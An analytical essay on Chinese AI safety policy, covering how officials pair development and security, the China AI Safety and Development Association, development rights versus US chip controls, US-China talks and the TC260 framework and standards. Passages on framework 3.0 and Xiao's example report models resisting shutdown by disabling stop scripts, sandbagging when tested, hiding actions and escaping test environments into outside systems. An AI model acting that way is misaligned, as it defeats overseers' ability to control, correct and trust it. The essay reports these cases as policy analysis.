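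The closest versions of the phrase are in English, in Yao's article and in essays by Qi and Xiao. Qi lists "balancing development and security" among the principles of China's position on military AI, and Xiao's May essay mentions official documents on "balancing innovation and safety". All three writers are explaining Chinese policy to foreigners at that point. When Xiao and Qi turn to why Americans should talk to China, they use other arguments. Whether writers use the phrase seems to depend more on their purpose than on the language they are writing in.

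This counts somewhat against the idea that scholars use the phrase mainly as protection. If so, it should appear most often in Chinese texts, which the officials who could punish them read. But the sample is only a handful of texts, most of them connected with Tsinghua, and writers can protect themselves in other ways, such as quoting officials. Lu quotes the Politburo, and the translation of Xiao's article quotes both Xi and the Foreign Ministry.

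Calls for "balance" are even weaker evidence. According to the organisers' summary of a session at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2026, it was Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate from the London School of Economics, who asked for a balance between innovation and safety. At the same session, Xue Lan of Tsinghua asked for "tolerant and prudent" regulation of AI agents, a phrase from China's generative AI rules.

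### Brakes, graphs and public goods

Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, has been the best-placed official to argue that safety helps development. He did so at Davos on 21 January 2025, in answer to a question. The official account, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), has a sentence about "the right balance between development and security", just after which he compares AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not feel safe accelerating without being sure of the brake. *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025) translates the end of the remark as "we can't confidently press the accelerator".

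Daniel Zhang, then the outgoing chief executive of Alibaba, had made the comparison before Ding. He called the accelerator and the brakes "equally important" in a speech in Shandong province, the South China Morning Post reported in *Alibaba's AI development could be stop-and-go, as outgoing CEO highlights regulatory restraint*. Zhang treated them as two separate needs, whereas Ding presented good brakes as a reason to drive faster, though he did not say when the driver should brake. Ding's version makes safety much easier to promote to a ministry that wants growth.

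The comparison also doesn't explain why China should talk to anyone, since drivers can look after their own brakes. Ding argued for cooperation separately, warning that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and likely danger that people neglect. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time the term had been applied to international AI competition, and officials' earlier use of it about finance had accompanied government action. But Ding wanted the United Nations at the centre of any rules, and the official account doesn't mention talks with Washington.

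Other writers present safety as a competitive strength. Lu's essay calls safety and governance "the key to winning" (决胜的关键). In Paris, Fu Ying defended China's open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect, as easier to check for faults than the closed models of some large foreign companies. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, agreed on the same panel that openness helps people find problems, but worried that criminals could misuse the models. An advocate who presents safety as an advantage also has less reason to share it with a rival.

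Scientists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, have drawn the pairing of development and security as a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a principle for balancing safety and capability on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Its corresponding author, Zhou Bowen, also holds a post at Tsinghua. The graph has capability on one axis and safety on the other, and the two rise at the same rate along a 45-degree line. A developer whose models became more capable without becoming safer would move off the line.

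The two axes have no common unit. If a model's score in mathematics doubles, the graph cannot show how much safer the model must become, because the slope depends on the scale that the researchers choose. The laboratory has since made the idea more practical. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) assessed risks from advanced models in seven domains and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones. These zones need thresholds, from which a developer can learn more than from a slope. The 45-degree principle also allows for slowing down, at least in theory, because a developer whose safety work lags could return to the line by waiting for it to catch up.

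Advocates also describe AI safety as a global public good. Xue Lan was the main drafter of a 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions that made this case. A public good is something that people can enjoy without paying for it and without using it up, so each of them is tempted to leave the cost to others. If AI safety works like this, each country benefits when the other's companies prevent a disaster, but both will probably spend too little unless they agree to spend more. Unlike the brakes comparison, this argument gives China a reason to cooperate. But it applies to cooperation with every country that builds advanced AI, which Chinese officials often prefer to pursue through the UN.

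### An association for safety and development

The United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and other countries followed. China announced its counterpart in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI Action Summit, and included both development and safety in the name. In English it is called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

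The Association is a group of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research laboratories
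- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which both work under the industry ministry.

Fu Ying explained in Paris that China had chosen a network so that everyone working on AI safety could take part, and that the network had government support. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found no sign that the Association had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models itself, although several members do. Its main job was to represent China abroad. They were puzzled by the inclusion of the Center for Information Industry Development, which had little connection with AI, and suggested that it might have been included to represent development.

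The association's English name puts safety before development, and its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and growth at home. That may be right, but the founders did not always put safety first in English. In a news item the day after the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, one of the organisers, gave the English name as the "China AI Development and Safety Association".

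The Association's founding initiative, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages, gives better evidence of tailoring. The English text describes countries as willing to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", while the Chinese has "AI development and safety governance" (人工智能发展和安全治理). The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could threaten human survival, but the Chinese calls only for early warning. Both versions call for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, so the Chinese text still contains serious safety proposals, though it commits its readers to slightly less.

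Singer and colleagues believe that the scientists and scholars behind the Association are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk, but that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, including both goals in the name suited people who supported the Association for different reasons.

### Why China shouldn't just do it alone

A Chinese official could accept that falling behind is dangerous and accidents are damaging, yet still conclude that China should build better models and safeguards by itself. Lu's essay comes close to this view. He recommends pushing AI development, regulating AI safety and investing in governance. He wants countries to negotiate international norms, but he doesn't propose talks with the United States, which he describes as trying to cut China off from chips, capital and talent.

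Cross-border risk strengthens the case for talks with Washington but doesn't justify them by itself, because China has other options. It could improve its defences against foreign cyberattacks or, as Ding suggested, seek rules through the UN. An advocate of talks also has to argue that some of the danger depends on what Americans do or believe, that talking can change this, and that China would gain more than it conceded.

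Xiao's argument about mistaken attacks largely explains why China would need talks as well as better defences. Suppose an American AI system malfunctions and disrupts a Chinese power company. Better Chinese defences might limit the damage, but they would not show Beijing whether the Americans had meant it. Only the Americans can provide that information, and Beijing has to believe them. The same is true in reverse when a Chinese system fails, so neither country can solve this problem alone, however advanced its technology becomes.

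Qi would therefore have officials use an emergency channel only to find out whether an AI incident was real or faked, and contained or spreading, leaving the question of blame until later. But a government that had carried out an attack could use the same channel to call it an accident. Qi admits that recognising a common risk is not enough to overcome mutual suspicion. The channel would be most useful if the two sides had already used it for minor incidents and found each other's reports reliable.

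Xiao's chief example is less persuasive. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it, which Xiao takes as proof that international cooperation matters. The incident does show that Chinese technology can be useful to Americans in an emergency, but open-source models are free to download, so this one could help without any talks between governments.

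When Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised the dangers of AI in Beijing in 2019, Fu Ying told them that humans could probably control the machines if China and the United States worked together with other countries. If countries used advanced AI against each other, the machines were more likely to win. Her case for talks adds the premise that competition between the two countries is itself a cause of the danger, which would mean that a policy of building AI alone adds to that danger.

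### Is risk itself something to compete over?

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, questioned whether the two countries are discussing the same thing. She asked why scientists keep agreeing that AI threatens everyone while their countries keep competing, and answered that defining the risk is part of the competition. Nuclear weapons have measurable effects, such as blast and radiation, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover. Each country can therefore promote the definition that suits it.

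Americans, in her account, emphasise existential risk from frontier models, which makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europeans emphasise ethics, where they have experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. She finds that companies likewise choose safety tests that favour their own methods. A country or company that gets its definition of safety accepted as "scientific consensus" gains power over markets and rules.

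Dong's argument would be a problem for any advocate who starts from shared risk, because if she is right, a Chinese official who agrees to discuss loss of control may already have accepted an American agenda. She applies the argument even to China, in a state newspaper, though she describes the Chinese position more kindly than the others.

Dong's picture of the United States was already a little out of date when she wrote in September 2025. Singer and colleagues report that Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that February that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". American scientists and companies were still warning about existential risk, but their government was not using it to set the terms for China. Chinese scientists had been giving similar warnings for years.

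Xiao's Foreign Policy article offers one way around the problem by borrowing its categories from the International AI Safety Report, which divides the risks into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects. More than 100 experts wrote the report, including a member of Concordia AI, and Chinese scientists were among its advisers, so it is harder to dismiss as an American list. Dong could reply that this is the kind of scientific consensus she had in mind. Sun's plan for a shared classification of risks is more vulnerable to her objection, since someone would have to decide which risks to rank highest.

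Dong accepts that the dangers are real however people define them, and that technical research and emergency plans remain essential. She thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary, but she does not consider cooperation hopeless. She would let countries try different systems and learn from each other.

In her essay for the 2026 CISS collection, she applies this to disinformation. A fake video can cause a diplomatic crisis within hours, while experts may need days or weeks to examine it. She compares this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments set up a hotline the following year. She proposes that China and the United States give each other a few hours to check suspicious material before responding in public, and that they make their technical labels for AI-generated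 images readable in both countries.

The two governments could deal with a fake video without either accepting the other's view of AI's greatest danger, because both can see the video and need only time to check it. This approach would work less well for loss of control, because they would first have to agree on what a dangerous model looks like.

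## How Chinese diplomacy ties AI safety to development rights

When Chinese diplomats discuss AI safety, they usually add that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, a claim that advocates such as Xiao and Sun seldom make in their essays. The diplomats direct it mainly at American export controls on advanced chips. Defending this right gives Beijing a reason to want safety talks even if it worries little about accidents, because a government that helps write the rules can more easily object when others use them to exclude it. American officials, in turn, have reason to suspect that Beijing's real interest in the talks is access to chips.

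In 1986, the UN General Assembly declared development a human right belonging to "every human person and all peoples". In its AI diplomacy, China assigns this right to countries, which in practice means that governments hold it.

### Equal emphasis and equal rights in the 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before. Chinese officials had presumably drafted the Initiative by then, but they could have been responding to the first round of chip controls, imposed a year earlier.

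The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on all countries in the same sentence to put equal emphasis on development and security and to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". Xi used the same four adjectives in his 2014 speech on Asian security, where he explained "sustainable" as equal emphasis on development and security. The pairing guides officials' planning inside China, but the Initiative applies it to how governments should treat each other, and "common" security implies that no country should make itself safer at another's expense.

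The equal right to develop and use AI appears further down and applies to all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system. China then asks governments to share AI knowledge and make the technology available on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers created through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Beijing commonly uses "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and export controls. The text does not mention the United States or chips.

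The Initiative does not base the right to develop AI on its equal emphasis on development and security, but a diplomat can easily connect the right to that emphasis. A government that withholds chips from another country for security reasons fails the Initiative's standard both by putting security above development and by considering only its own security.

### Milder wording in 2024 and 2025

China next took the subject to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, with American support, on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries train people, obtain infrastructure and write their own rules. The resolution applies only to non-military AI. It keeps the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from an American-drafted resolution that the Assembly adopted in March, and calls for a "fair, open,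 inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

The United States gave up little by supporting the resolution, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding and Washington regards its chip controls as a security measure, not as commercial discrimination. But Beijing gained a sentence with American support that it can quote against those controls.

China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released in July 2025, is milder still. The full English text (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025) contains neither the sentence on equal emphasis nor the one on equal rights, and it does not object to exclusive groups or coercive measures. It proposes to "reduce and remove technology barriers" without mentioning who put them up. Premier Li Qiang did complain at the conference in Shanghai, where he warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new international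 organisation, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Perhaps China wanted a plan that foreign companies and research institutes could join without taking sides.

The plan's safety proposals are more detailed than the Initiative's. They include timely risk assessments, testing by level of risk, shared information about threats and preparation for emergencies. Under capacity-building, the plan also calls for leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's test results instead of requiring its own tests. Such arrangements are common in goods trade, where they make it harder for an importing country to use safety as an excuse to keep out foreign products.

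The plan also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" but doesn't define "sensitive". American officials would certainly apply the word to advanced chips, and China could apply it to its own technology too. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin cited media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese open-source models. She couldn't tell whether the motive was safety or fear of leaking know-how.

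### Xi's speech and a new organisation in Shanghai

Xi tied AI safety more closely to China's objection to exclusion in July 2026, when he addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarises the speech as four observations. In the second, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. He then called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The speech thus includes the objection to American policy in its observation on safety, whereas the 2023 Initiative covers human control and technological barriers in separate paragraphs.

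According to Arcesati, the speech also contained Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk of AI in particular. This helped advocates considerably, because they could now quote the general secretary on the risk that worries them most. But the same passage also contains his complaint about overstretched security.

The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier. According to Caixin Global (2026), the founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system. Its position outside the UN is awkward for China, whose 2025 plan called the UN the "main channel" for governing digital technology, although António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. The founding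 agreement states that WAICO's aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to the Botswana newspaper Daily News (2026).

Xi's specific promises in Shanghai were about development. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. It would also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Xi did not announce a comparable programme for testing dangerous models. Few countries in the organisation are likely to need one, as most do not build frontier AI.

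That limits what WAICO can do for safety. Most of the companies that make the most capable models are American, so WAICO's members could agree on excellent rules for these models without affecting most of their makers. Advocates who fear loss of control over AI therefore still need talks with Washington. WAICO does give Beijing a group of governments with their own reasons to complain about exclusion. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to five countries, to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there. Two of the five, Indonesia and Brazil, are WAICO founders.

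Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the organisation is partly a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI products. She considers the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but wants a broader range of countries to join before she calls it a success. If she is right about the motive, an equal right to develop AI could in practice mean, for many members, being able to buy it from a Chinese supplier.

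### What joint rules would protect

In November 2024 the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* If those institutes agree on what counts as a safe model, their governments can use that definition to decide which models their hospitals and banks may buy. Chinese companies would then have to meet a standard that no Chinese expert helped write.

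Under joint rules, a Chinese company whose model had passed an agreed test could demand the same treatment as an American one, and a government that still banned it would have to give a reason other than safety. Safety cooperation can protect development rights in this way. This also explains why Cai Cuihong rejects frameworks that Washington defines alone.

The protection is much weaker for chips. Washington restricts them because of what China's military and AI industry might do with more computing power. A Chinese laboratory could pass every safety test and still not qualify to buy the best processors, because Washington is concerned about China having the model even if it is safe. Joint rules can also keep Chinese models out of foreign markets, since other countries could ban a model that failed an agreed test and point out that China had signed the rules.

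Chinese leaders have nevertheless brought the same pairing of safety and development into their dealings with Washington. In September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and use their respective strengths instead of "erecting mutual barriers", according to Sputnik's paraphrase of the Chinese account (*China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits*, 2026). Days later, Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, told Newsweek that Washington should not draw an "iron curtain" around AI and that the two sides should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (*China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI*, 2026).

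### Chips in Geneva, and after

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 was the first test of how talks go when China raises AI safety and development rights together. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the American delegation brought up the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected strongly to American restrictions, including those on chips. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually handle the technical side of AI governance. According to a Carnegie commentary by Singer (2026), the Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

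Raising chip controls had advantages for Beijing. The Americans wanted the meeting, so China had some leverage. Officials at home might also have thought the delegation had accepted the controls if it discussed catastrophic risk for a day without mentioning them. But the American specialists were not there to negotiate the controls, and discussing chips left less time for model testing. Raising the issue also gave critics in Washington an example they were still using two years later.

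By 2026 chips had largely disappeared from the leaders' agenda on AI. After the May summit the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls", as quoted in Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026). But Trump said the subject had come up, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Trivium thinks Beijing no longer saw relief from the controls as a top priority, since it was restricting imports of American chips to help Chinese manufacturers. If so, industrial policy may explain the change better than any decision to keep trade disputes out of safety talks.

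Some Chinese and American experts want to keep the safety talks free of disputes over access to technology. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, never mentions chips in his agenda for the talks. He comes closest to development rights when he suggests that open-source technology and shared "foundational algorithms" could help poorer countries catch up. On the American side, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) take a similar position in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They would limit the talks to technical problems such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

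Keeping safety talks separate from disputes over development lets engineers from the two countries talk directly, and it gives the talks a chance of surviving the next chip dispute. But it also deprives China of leverage. Washington could get everything it wanted on safety, then tighten chip controls the following week without losing anything in the safety talks. Chinese officials who doubted the talks could then say that cooperation had done nothing to protect development.

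In November 2026, Washington announced new licence rules just before the Shenzhen summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect the country's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, but none of the remarks quoted in the article mentioned the AI talks. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting mentioned human control of AI but not chips, according to *Warm embrace, fragile truce* by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

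However, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who set up the AI dialogue in September, also lead the trade talks. They can keep chips off one meeting's agenda, but each will remember what the other did at the last meeting. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the prospects for safety talks had probably narrowed since the Nvidia scandal, because Beijing could see the administration fighting over chip policy and didn't know whom to talk to. MacCarthy (2026) was more hopeful in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*. He expected Congress or the administration to tighten the controls and the dialogue to go ahead anyway.

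### The American case against linkage

Many American specialists object to any trade of chips for safety. Singer argues that Washington should reject, as it did in 2024, a deal that eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Under such a deal, China would have the chips on delivery, but the United States would spend years trying to verify that Chinese laboratories were keeping their promises. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor reports the harsher view that Beijing will use the talks as cover for complaints about export controls. The contributor concedes that this "may be true" but adds that China has paid more attention to AI risks since the Geneva meeting.

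A Bloomberg column reprinted by Jewish World Review also objected on moral grounds, arguing that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips". If both countries would suffer from an AI disaster, each should want to prevent it without getting concessions in return. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, disagrees. He would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact because he thinks they are "an act of aggression" and have failed to stop China building powerful AI.

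Other Americans see the chip controls as a safety measure in themselves. In a May 2026 policy memo, summarised by Domino Theory, the AI company Anthropic argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will rush to release products and spend less time making them safe, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, added that a larger lead would let Washington write the rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them.

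The argument depends on two uncertain assumptions. The first is that controls will keep China well behind. Mallaby doubts this, and MacCarthy thinks controls mainly speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. The second is that the United States will use its lead to be more cautious, when it could equally use it to go faster. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories, so it stands to gain from the policy whether or not the policy makes anyone safer.

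Chinese advocates could not easily accept this argument, because it makes everyone's safety depend on China staying behind, and the Party treats technological backwardness as a danger to national survival. Cai replies that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the dialogue that safety talks might become another way to contain China. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive called in an essay for slower AI development and continued chip controls, the Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering. The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, as reported in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering'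 about China* (2026).

Xiao was gentler in May, when she asked Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance through "technological containment". Yuyuan Tantian also seems to view AI governance this way.

The two American objections don't fit together well. If chip controls are a safety measure, China can reasonably ask to discuss them in safety talks. If they are a tool of economic and military competition, the Americans can keep them out of those talks but can't also present them as a contribution to everyone's security. An American official could correctly answer that governments take many safety measures without negotiating them, but this still leaves China subject to a safety policy in which it has no say, which is what the development-rights argument opposes.

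### Cooperation without computing power

Even if both governments agree to leave chips out of the talks, export controls will affect what they can do together. Safety research needs computing power because researchers have to run a frontier model many times, often after retraining it, to find out whether it can help design a virus or will resist shutdown. A Chinese laboratory with too few advanced chips must choose between that work and building its next model, and commercial pressure favours the latter. The controls could therefore make Chinese AI less safe while slowing its development.

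Access to models is a similar problem. According to another contributor to ChinaFile, Chinese officials tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. They had an obvious defensive reason to ask, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help a country fix those in its own power grid. But the same model could also help China attack the American grid, so the Americans' reason to refuse was just as obvious.

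That leaves mostly the exchange of information, such as the incident warnings and testing practices that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover. Sharing these does not require the United States to export chips to China. It could prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments and might improve how both test their models. But it would not satisfy anyone who took the 2023 Initiative's call to share AI knowledge literally, and it gives Chinese safety researchers no additional capacity.

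### Whether the right has a limit

The 2023 Initiative attaches some conditions to AI development. Countries should develop AI "on the premise of ensuring social security", meaning the security of society. Developers should keep AI under human control, governments should stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it, and major powers should be prudent about its military uses. The most specific conditions protect governments from foreign AI. Anyone supplying AI abroad must obey the laws of the receiving country, and China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's social system. These conditions also serve political security, the Party's main concern at home.

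The conditions set no threshold of capability or danger above which a country loses the right to build a system. The Initiative also doesn't name anyone who could decide that a country had broken them. It favours consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". The 2025 plan and Xi's speech call for better monitoring, but neither sets a threshold or names anyone to judge violations.

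If a country's leading laboratory built a system it could not reliably control, the laboratory would fail to meet the Initiative's condition on human control. But if another government responded by cutting off the supply of chips, it would be imposing a unilateral coercive measure, which the Initiative also opposes. A joint response would be acceptable, but under a consensus rule the country at fault would have to agree to it. The UN Security Council could act without that country's consent, unless the country was a permanent member with a veto, as China and the United States are.

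The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China joined in 1992, is a precedent in international law for a right to develop a dangerous technology within limits. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, but countries must exercise that right in line with the treaty's ban on spreading nuclear weapons, and those without such weapons must accept inspections. A Chinese advocate could propose the same structure for frontier AI and point out that Beijing already accepts it for reactors. But the treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. If an AI version gave China and the United States similar privileges, many of the governments that signed up to WAICO would probably see it as another exclusive group.

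## What Chinese rules and standards count as an AI risk

Chinese scholars take the least political risk when they warn of a danger that a regulator has already listed, because they can present the warning as help with existing policy. Two official lists matter most for AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework covers risks ranging from poor training data to machines escaping human control, but it is guidance, not law. The standards for chatbots and other generative AI services are narrower, and in practice companies must meet them before launching a product. These standards list forbidden political content first and leave out most of the catastrophic risks that advocates want to discuss with Americans.

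### Three versions of the framework

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version of the framework every September since 2024. It prepared the third version with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released").

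In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said the framework isn't compulsory but gives regulators a "yardstick" (标尺) for judging companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the Cyberspace Administration keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. Ignoring the framework isn't illegal, but a company that does so may have a harder time with its regulator.

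The first version treated loss of control as a distant possibility. It did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. The second version added a trigger, a sudden, unexpectedly large jump in machine intelligence. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控) one of the framework's principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called this a "major leap" because the goal had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, China Daily reported. In a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website, he wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

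TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version, treats part of the danger as already present. It describes reported cases of models that refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the script meant to stop them. Other models detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. This closely resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face that Xiao Qian cites, though the framework names no company. The framework classes this behaviour as a model defect, in the same list as made-up answers, so a Chinese engineer can discuss it as a technical fault without taking a position on whether machines will seize power.

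The 2026 preface also says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn and improve by themselves. It asks whether the speed and direction of that progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The closest wording in 2025 was the sudden leap in intelligence. But the preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), which is much weaker than a limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

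TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) already counted misuse as an AI risk. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and produce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help build cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. The 2025 version gave knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons its own entry. Sheehan and Singer described that version as a comprehensive account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China, the 2025 version also sorted risks more finely than the first and introduced principles for grading them.

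The 2026 version covers cyberattacks in much more detail. It warns that novices can launch complex attacks by typing instructions in everyday language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail. It also warns that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may decide to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate goal.

### What the framework puts first

The third version's principles begin with equal emphasis on development and security. The same sentence makes AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), a phrase Party documents have long used for economic growth. Preventing risk is the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点), which sounds just as important but does not rank it first. An official who wants faster AI development can therefore cite even China's most detailed official text on AI risk.

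Later in the sentence, the framework calls for research into "consensus" guidelines on catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险的共识性准则). This wording is very useful to advocates of talks, since China can't reach an international consensus alone. But the framework recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai, for international cooperation. The United States is not a member, so advocates still have to explain why Washington should be involved.

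The framework also lists export controls and other "unilateral coercive measures" by "certain countries" as supply chain risks. It counts these among AI's inherent safety risks, the same broad class as design flaws and poisoned data. This would cause trouble in any talks, because an American negotiator who accepted the framework as a shared list of risks would be agreeing that American chip controls make AI unsafe. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, adds that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to choose sides.

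On 15 September 2026, a day after the framework's release, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when journalists asked him about warnings from American AI researchers. He said that countries should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and that China put equal emphasis on development and security, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Scholars who warn of loss of control can now quote a technical committee and a diplomat as well as Xi.

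### What companies actually have to test

On 25 April 2025 the Standardization Administration released three national standards for generative AI, which took effect that November. They cover the security of the service as a whole, its training data, and the labeling of that data. The main standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and problems specific to certain uses.

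All three standards are officially only "recommended", but AI Safety in China explains that they are requirements in practice, because companies must submit their lists of banned keywords and their test data when they register a service with the regulator. The requirements are also easy to check. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every language the service supports and is updated at least once a month. It must also fine-tune the model on at least 200 examples for each risk. Regulators made one large concession to industry, cutting the share of data labelling that companies must devote to safety from 30% in the draft to 3%.

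An early technical document for the main standard mentioned deception, self-replication and the ability to create malware or biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed that passage before publishing the draft national standard and never restored it. They may have thought such risks were too speculative for products already on sale, or too hard to test. A company could meet the 2025 standards without testing how its model responded to attempts to shut it down.

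In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies had promised something closer to that by endorsing AI safety commitments, according to Concordia AI. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. They pledged to test their models, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for such safeguards.

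### Colville's objection

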